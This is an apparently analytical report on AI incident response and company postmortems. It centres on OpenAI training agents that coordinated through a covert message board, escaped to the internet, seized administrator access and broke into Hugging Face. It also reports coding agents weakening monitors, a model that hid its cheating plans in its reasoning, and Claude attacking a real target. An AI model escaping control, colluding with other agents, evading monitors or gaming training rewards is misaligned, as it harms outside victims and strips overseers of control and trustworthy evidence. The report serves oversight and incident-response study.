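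Sixty of the 96 outages were not directly related to machine learning. Jobs ran in the wrong order, servers became overloaded, and engineers released changes to settings without testing them properly. Causes of the outages that did involve machine learning included training that settled on an unexpected result and a change in the examples the model had to judge.

This is a good reason to check for ordinary faults first, but the proportion may not hold elsewhere because it comes from a single pipeline built years before AI agents existed. The sample also contains only failures that somebody noticed and wrote up. A model whose predictions get slightly worse is easier to miss than an overloaded server, which sets off an alarm, because it may never cause an outage. Some incidents would also be hard to classify. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved both software flaws and learned behaviour.

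### How security teams respond to a break-in

The standard American guide to handling computer break-ins is Special Publication 800-61, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many teams still work from the four phases in its 2012 edition: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. NIST (2026) lists these phases in the programme of a workshop on AI incidents. In April 2025, NIST replaced the 2012 edition (NIST, 2025) with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), which groups the work under six functions. Govern, identify and protect cover the preparation, and detect, respond and recover cover the incident itself. Teams are supposed to act on lessons as soon as they learn them rather than wait for a final meeting.

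Responders often have to choose between containing an attack and preserving evidence of it. Switching off a machine stops the intruder but erases its memory, while leaving it on lets the team watch the intruder but risks more damage. When there is time, responders copy the memory and disk before they do anything else. They also keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held each piece of evidence and what they did with it, so that others can rule out tampering.

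Security teams share what they find as indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as an internet address or an account name, that show a particular intruder has been in a system. Indicators helped solve the Hugging Face case. Besides the matching stolen credentials, OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies could establish the connection without first exchanging all their logs.

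### Where these procedures fail for AI

AI incidents can happen without an attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, lists user error and data drift, a gradual change in the data that a model receives, among the causes of such incidents. Agents can also do harm by themselves. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer rejected it. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

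Security software often looks for stolen credentials or unauthorized accounts, but the agents that set up the message board at OpenAI in May used a login the company had given them and did not need to exploit any flaw. Blocking a single machine may not help much either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's workshop said an agent may be able to use several connected services, so responders may have to withdraw its permissions everywhere.

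Developers may also have no way to patch what a model has learned. OpenAI repaired its server in early July, but it had trained the model behind most of the break-in during the weeks when agents could reach the message board and the internet through that server. OpenAI mentions this timing but doesn't say what effect it had. If the training rewarded runs in which agents used the board, the model could have kept that behavior after the board was gone. On 8 July, OpenAI's agents built a new board in a different way.

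Recovery is also harder to recognise than it is for a website, which has recovered when its pages load. OpenAI's rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed later that day, which suggested that the rebuild had worked, but agents reached the internet about 35 hours after those attempts. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used them to regain administrator access, which retiring the first model would not have prevented.

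NIST accepts that its guidance has gaps. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the workshop in November. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the report warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

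### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing before they broke into Hugging Face. The incident began on 8 May, when an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not access and tried to get them through the server that supplies software packages to agents. On 12 May another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI describes what people and monitors saw next as follows.

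| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitors saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to a hacking test and found the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
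| 4 to 5 July | The server failed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs that agents had taken administrator control | Staff took the server offline, saved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws |
| 7 July | No new warning | The hacking tests resumed |
| 16 to 17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
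| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of accounts connected with the server | Responders investigated, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks the worst in hindsight, because the responders already knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. In a blameless review, investigators would ask why continuing seemed sensible. The staff may have taken a network scan as a sign that the test was working, since the agents were supposed to be hacking. They also had no agreed list of agent behaviours that they had to escalate. OpenAI began drawing one up only afterwards.

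Stopping that one test might not have prevented the break-in. Agents in other runs had been using the board since May, and they escaped in July through a flaw that nobody had found yet. To prevent the break-in, someone would have had to treat the board as a problem with the models and look for it in every run.

The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents could have ordered this, but when OpenAI repaired the server on 5 and 6 July, they did not know that the board existed or why messages between agents mattered. They saw a compromised server, which called for a security fix, and the tests resumed the next day. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it in June. In CAST's terms, the leaders had a wrong process model because this feedback did not reach them.

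The alert on 19 July was partly luck. It was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI writes that such activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If those agents had been less active, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face recognised the server's name in its logs. Google's template has a heading for this kind of luck, because a team that overlooks it may give its monitoring too much credit.

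Google's triggers would have required a postmortem after the outage of 4 July, but they would not have required the tests to stay off until it was written. A website loses money every hour it is down, so its engineers normally restore service first. A test of an AI model can usually wait, so when agents have just taken over a server, a company could reasonably finish at least a short review before it restarts anything.

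Even after OpenAI understood the incident, containing it took more than a week. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff had reportedly shut down everything that ran on the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. A company can't be sure it has stopped a model unless it can quickly list every running copy.

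These facts come from OpenAI, which decided what to publish. The company concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Who can stop a run

OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its research, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams who receive the page can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

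Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to let the 27 June test continue. It continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. People still decide whether to stop a test, but OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools that would halt every test of a given kind at once. It is also specifying which teams must take part in a response and who may isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

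How well a developer investigates its own incidents depends on how it rates them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI pages its security team immediately only for incidents rated P0, its highest severity level. In October the company disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour, and neither case was rated P0. An agent that disables a monitor makes the next problem harder to find, though the lower ratings are understandable if severity measures damage, since neither agent was attacking anything. Google's engineers treat a monitoring failure as grounds for a postmortem even if no user noticed anything.

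Rating every such event P0 would produce many false alarms, and people who receive many false alarms start to dismiss them. A 30-minute limit could then turn into a routine of quickly declaring alarms false. Companies could measure this with unannounced drills, in which they stage a harmless imitation of a serious incident and record how long the staff on duty take to stop it.

The safety frameworks that developers publish offer little help with such decisions. They mostly set out which safeguards a company will apply once a model becomes capable of something dangerous, and give less guidance on what to do when a running agent misbehaves. Anthropic's framework of October 2024 was fairly specific for its time. In it, the company promised internal procedures for pausing training, for a security breach involving the model's weights and for serious failures of a released model's safeguards, and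 promised to run exercises to practise them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a company can meet that requirement with a poor plan.

At OpenAI, a group of senior safety staff assesses models and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Neither group is suited to making a decision within half an hour at night. Whoever is on duty has to have the authority to stop a run, and needs to know that nobody will punish them for stopping an expensive experiment over a false alarm. Allspaw's argument about blame therefore applies before an incident as well as after it.

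### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task, or the measures that keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The limits can be implicit, and an event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company. The agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

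A control incident is caused by an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is something that happens to a computer system or its information. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment can therefore cause a control incident without hacking anything. Under this definition, OpenAI's staff could have classified what they saw in May and June as control incidents, weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

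The definition excludes attacks in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, because the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed. An executive of the security company Mitiga objects to this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The exclusion has some logic, since a model that obeys an attacker may need a different remedy from one that exceeds its task unprompted. But responders often can't tell which has happened until they have investigated. Hugging Face at first thought a human attacker had directed the agents. The response should therefore begin the same way in both cases, and responders can classify the incident later.

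National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the advice on responding to incidents. Companies should save the model's weights and intermediate versions, the environment in which it ran, and logs that agents cannot alter, including records of actions the system rejected. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. The company should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, check whether those were involved, and cancel any credentials the agents had obtained. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that shutdown rules should cover cases in which a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. OpenAI's response to its two coding agents fell short of this advice, since nothing stopped either run automatically.

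The advice to pause similar agents might have mattered most in June, because it is based on the possibility that other runs of the model share the bad behaviour. The advice on restarting is to first confirm that the company's strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' actions. This is less reassuring, because OpenAI's repairs of early July could have passed such a replay, and agents still found another way out. A better test would also have new agents attempt the same task in a sealed copy of the environment, so that the company could see what they try.

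The agencies add that recovery from an incident during training should not reinforce the behaviour involved or make it harder to detect, a precaution that has no equivalent in ordinary computer security. In the OpenAI study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but stopped writing down its intention. A developer that responds to an incident by penalising suspicious reasoning could therefore end up with transcripts that look clean, and lose much of the evidence needed to investigate the next incident.

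## How thorough and candid are the postmortems that AI companies publish?

Companies write most postmortems for their own staff, and the public sees only the ones they choose to release. A published postmortem also has to reassure customers and sometimes regulators, so readers need a way to judge whether it explains the failure or mainly apologises for it. The practices of safety boards and of Google's engineers suggest six criteria:

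- a dated timeline, including when staff first noticed the problem
- a causal account that reaches people's decisions as well as the technical fault
- evidence that an outsider could check
- an admission of any warnings that staff missed
- specific remedies, each with an owner and a deadline
- later follow-up on whether the remedies worked.

### How far back the explanations go

OpenAI explained twice why the GPT-4o update it released in late April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In the first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. When a longer second post appeared, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, recalled that he had called the first "relatively thin" (Willison (2025)). Another commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called the first post "paper thin".

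OpenAI published the longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI explained that it had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI also said that some expert testers had told it before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. It called this decision "the wrong call". OpenAI may still have been collecting facts in April, but the April post could have mentioned the testers' concerns, because they had raised them before the launch.

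Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) gives much more technical detail. It followed weeks of complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found three bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for very long documents. The second, a faulty setting, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most probable next word from the list that Claude chooses from.

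Anthropic's engineers had seen that last symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users. Anthropic explains only that its testing was too unreliable to detect the damage. It does not say how many complaints would have led it to investigate sooner.

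In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its coding agent. On 4 March it had reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff". On 26 March it made a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had taken its earlier steps. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which worsened the code Claude wrote.

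Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes "in full". The same article quotes the company on its efforts to add capacity. The postmortem does not discuss whether a shortage of computing power influenced the decision to make Claude reason less, an obvious question because less reasoning also costs less to run.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has given the shallowest explanations. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement, which blames an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt at about 3:15 am on 14 May. xAI added that someone had circumvented its review process, but not who, what exactly they had changed or how they got past the review. An explanation that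 stops at one person's misconduct leaves out why the company's systems allowed one person to do this.

xAI did better in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the failure to an update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. Staff then tested which lines of the prompt were responsible, and named three. As Willison (2025) quotes them, one told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This was a counterfactual test on the model, though xAI published no rates. It also didn't explain why the old instructions were still in the code.

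OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face break-in is far longer than any of these. It traces the agents' behaviour to rewards in training, which few companies have done in public. But OpenAI limited the report to technical lessons and wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The report therefore covers why the agents misbehaved in much more depth than why staff let the tests continue.

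Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July 2026 explains Claude's break-ins during tests only as the result of a "misunderstanding" with its contractor. That misunderstanding accounts for how Claude could reach real systems, but not for why one Claude model attacked a target it had identified as real.

| Document | Cause named | Where the explanation stops | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on flattery, April 2025 | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Training | The testers' doubts |
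| OpenAI on flattery, May 2025 | Several training changes combined | The decision to launch | How much the flattery increased |
| xAI on Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to the prompt | One person's misconduct | What changed, and how it got past review |
| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions back in use | Three lines of the prompt | Why the old instructions were still there |
| Anthropic on Claude, September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Weak tests | How many answers two of the bugs affected |
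| Anthropic on Claude Code, April 2026 | Three product changes | A choice of speed over quality | Whether computing costs mattered |
| Anthropic on test break-ins, July 2026 | Internet access that should have been closed | A misunderstanding with a contractor | Who should have closed it |
| OpenAI on Hugging Face, August 2026 | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents | Training rewards and technical controls | Why staff let the tests continue |

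The companies explain failures most precisely when the cause is an ordinary software bug. Anthropic described the exact arithmetic mismatch behind one of its bugs. OpenAI wrote only that its training changes "may have" combined to produce flattery, and it reported no experiment that separated their effects.

### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem offers the best evidence, because it includes code that someone with the same kind of chip could run to reproduce a bug. It also reports that a routing error at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Outsiders can't verify these figures, but they can see from them that the low starting percentage was a poor guide to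 how many people the routing error would reach.

Detailed timelines also expose mistakes. Anthropic dates the change behind its third bug to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. In the timeline of OpenAI's Hugging Face report, the entries for 26 May and 4 June both appear to record the first time agents reached an outside address of their choice through the software server. These discrepancies probably don't matter much, and readers can find them only because the companies published dates.

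The timeline in the last few pages of OpenAI's postmortem also contains facts that are missing from the main text. The main account begins with an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, but the timeline begins on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to the server. OpenAI writes in the main text that on 19 July agents obtained access tokens for the system that stores its passwords and keys. It discloses only in the timeline that they read 956 of these secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm that day. Axios reported this.

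In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) writes that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt that the agents received, any code, or the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. The report quotes a short note in which one agent asks for a missing file, but the longer message that it prints as an example is invented. Hugging Face's postmortem, published in July, is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems.

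The missing material also matters for explaining why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find solutions online, while the outside reviewers at METR and Redwood Research told Fortune that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scoring software. The public can't settle this disagreement without seeing more of what the agents wrote.

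xAI gave outsiders a different kind of evidence when it promised, in May 2025, to publish Grok's prompts. This allowed a simple check two months later. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for the line about political correctness in the published history and found that it wasn't there. This doesn't show that xAI's explanation was false, because the company had described the instructions as outdated, and they may have been older than the published history. But it does show that the published prompts did not let the public see everything that could affect Grok's answers.

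### Missed warnings and unfinished remedies

OpenAI and Anthropic both admit to missing warnings, though they concede more in some statements than in others. OpenAI's statement about the testers makes clear what the company should have done differently. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI wrote only that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anthropic admitted in September 2025 that it had known about growing complaints online but had not connected them with its own recent changes.

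xAI's July statement presents the response as prompt, but its times suggest otherwise. The company wrote that it saw the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and immediately began investigating. If the update went live at about 11 pm the night before and lasted 16 hours, Grok was still answering people at about 3 pm. Somebody either decided to leave it running or lacked the authority to stop it, and xAI did not explain which.

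Remedies are the weakest part of most of these documents. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic (in its two engineering postmortems) list many, but none has a named owner or a deadline. The companies may record owners and deadlines internally, as Google's template requires, but readers can't tell which fixes are finished and which are only planned. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI's "Changes made" section includes tools that the company "is developing" and a procedure described entirely in the future tense.

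Some promises are specific enough to check later. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process, and it published results from such tests when it released GPT-5 that August. xAI's record is worse. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that the company had already blamed one employee for a change to Grok's prompt in February 2025. Three months later it again promised to ensure that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.

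Anthropic's record is mixed. In September 2025 it promised more sensitive tests, but in its April 2026 postmortem it reported that its tests had again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. Both times, it explained that the early complaints had been hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. However, the 2026 problems were in Claude Code and related products, not in the servers that run the model. Anthropic wrote that it could immediately rule out those servers, so the earlier work may have helped. The 2026 postmortem doesn't mention the 2025 promises, though it would have been easy to compare the new failures with them.

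Anthropic's postmortem does include one useful test of the company's own review process. Anthropic gave the faulty code from 26 March to the AI reviewer it uses to check changes. With enough surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7, but not on the older Opus 4.6. The company therefore planned to give the reviewer more of that context. This is better evidence for a remedy than most companies provide, though a test on one bug can't establish how often the reviewer would catch others.

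### Cruise and the cost of leaving something out

A crash in 2023 shows how much an omission can harm a company. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

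Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the car. It published their reports together in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over rather than stay where it was. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on.

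Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met the mayor's staff the next morning. In meetings with city, state and federal officials that day, Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging, which nobody mentioned. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later insisted that it had seen only a version that ended when the car first stopped. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

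The law firm reviewed over 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no evidence that anyone had intended to deceive them. That conclusion became harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over crash reports that left out the dragging, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than these fines, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

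By the six criteria, Quinn Emanuel's report is better than almost anything AI developers have published. It reconstructs individual meetings and identifies which groups of employees knew what, and when. Cruise allowed this scrutiny only after it had lost its regulators' trust, and it chose and paid the investigators. But Quinn Emanuel had access to internal messages and was assigned to examine the company's decisions. Engineers asked to explain a software fault have little reason to look at those messages or decisions.

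### Are companies right to withhold so much?

Security is the best reason for withholding details. OpenAI's agents broke in through flaws in software that other companies also use, so publishing working attack code before those companies could install fixes would have put them at risk. This argument weakens once the fixes are available. It also applies much less to decisions than to code, since an attacker would learn little from an account of why staff let a test continue on 27 June.

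Trade secrets are a reasonable concern when a failure began in training, because a rival could learn something from details like the exact mix of rewards that OpenAI used for GPT-4o. But OpenAI could have kept that mix secret and still published how often the old and new versions flattered people on the same questions. Privacy limits both what companies can learn and what they can publish. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to people's conversations, and reported that this made its 2025 bugs harder to find.

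Companies seldom mention the risk of lawsuits in their postmortems, but lawyers clearly influence what goes into them. OpenAI wrote that it had brought in experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its outside lawyers. Such an arrangement can help keep experts' findings confidential. Cautious lawyers usually advise against admitting publicly that staff missed a warning. Cruise's case suggests that lawyers can underestimate the risk of leaving something out, since the company's omission led to penalties that the crash alone might not have brought.

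Critics want more than the companies offer. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did in its September 2025 postmortem. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, appreciated the details but wrote that they felt like "the minimum level of transparency". This seems a little harsh for a document that includes code and traffic figures. The complaint is much fairer when applied to remedies, because none of the reasons for secrecy prevents a company from publishing a deadline for each remedy. A company can also say who is responsible for a remedy without abandoning a blameless approach, since it can name a team or a job title.

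### The reports that nobody can grade

The grades cover only postmortems that companies chose to publish. Seven of the eight documents in the table concern failures that were already public. Users had noticed the flattery, the worse answers and Grok's remarks, and Hugging Face had announced its own break-in. Only Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure describes incidents the company found by searching its own records. These documents therefore provide very little evidence about how companies describe failures they could have kept quiet.

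Grading postmortems can also favour companies that disclose less. xAI's statement of May 2025 gives only one time of day, so it has no timeline that could be inconsistent. Google said nothing publicly about its own model's test break-ins until the press reported them, so outsiders had no explanation to criticise before then.

Systematic research on AI companies' postmortems is scarce. Georgetown Law's July 2025 *Tech Brief* compares companies' public statements about flattery with their actions, but covers only that problem. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they publish about their models in general, rather than on how well they explain a particular failure.

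A better study would start from incidents instead of documents. Researchers could draw a random sample of cases from the AI Incident Database, check whether each company published an explanation, and record the absence of one as a finding. Two people could then independently grade each explanation against fixed criteria and check a year later which promises the company had kept. This would still miss incidents that never became public. To estimate how many there are, researchers would need companies to publish a count of all their postmortems, including the ones they keep private.

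## Who can investigate an AI company from outside?

A company that writes its own postmortem decides what goes into it. An outside investigator can look further, but only with access to the company's records, models and staff. AI companies have so far granted that access by invitation, on terms they largely set. Two bills in the US Congress would create a public board to investigate cyber incidents, including those that involve AI.

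### The investigation at OpenAI

The fullest outside investigation so far followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent two days at its San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two days each time. The Indian Express reports that they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten each night.

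Greenblatt and his colleagues had to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked them to include the last question. The question is fair because many of the test's tasks were impossible, but it also draws attention to the test and away from how OpenAI trained its models.

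OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

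Shortly before the visits, METR published a description of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarises. METR got only part of what it had described at OpenAI.

| What METR had called for | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, but not the research model behind nearly all the rest |
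| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar episodes | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

OpenAI supplied even the transcripts in stages. It first provided about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators sampled messages from the agents' board and identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, but could trace only three of them to a transcript. On the last visit, OpenAI supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the board. The agents in the enlarged collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

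The extra visits corrected mistakes. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term the agents often used, was a stage in a shared project. They then learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to the others. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators might have published a badly mistaken account of how the agents organised themselves. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigators' access, but the investigators had no right to insist on it.

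### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not have read all the material in six days. Greenblatt and his colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They took no fee from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for this work.

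They say these AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the AI was "very credulous".

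A more basic problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand. A stronger safeguard would be to repeat the main analyses with a model from another developer, as the American guidance of October 2026 recommends. OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an openly available model on its own machines.

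### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than a hundred word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. After it commented on a draft, the investigators made further changes to emphasis and tone. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

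Greenblatt and his colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and this affected their decisions as they drafted and edited it and negotiated redactions. They still stand by their claims and think the investigation sets a strong precedent. Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the agents' reasoning.

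Buck Shlegeris, who runs Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably matters more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the secrecy. She argued that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

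The investigators publicly disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face and detailed the limits of their own access, which is some evidence that the company did not dictate their findings. But a wish to be invited back would be more likely to affect the report's wording and omissions, which readers cannot check. The report is valuable expert evidence about one week of the agents' behaviour. It is not an independent investigation of OpenAI, because the company chose the subject and could withdraw its cooperation at any time.

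METR's review of the break-ins by Anthropic's models was still only a plan at the end of August 2026. It may show whether another company would offer better terms, but an invitation from Anthropic would not oblige Irregular, which ran the tests, to hand over its records.

### The idea of a public investigator

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman began arguing in 2016 for independent oversight of important algorithms, and he proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. He wanted experts to review major systems before use, monitor them in operation and investigate their failures. This is a broader job than the NTSB's. A board that had approved a system would also have a conflict of interest if it later investigated that system's failure.

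A 2026 proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, is closer to the NTSB's actual role. In a Guardian article quoted at length in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside specialists such as METR.

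Arnold and Llerena also suggest limits to protect companies. An investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would cover only the incident that triggered it. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face overlapping inquiries. These limits are sensible, but confining the work to one incident could repeat a weakness of the METR investigation, in which investigators could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a pattern. A board would need permission to look at similar episodes in the same company's records.

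Members of Congress can also question AI companies by letter, but the companies do not have to answer. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* describes letters to the two companies, one with 29 signatures and the other with 22.

### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity called for review boards modelled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reports. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022. Its members were government officials and private security experts who kept their other jobs. The board had no power to demand evidence, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

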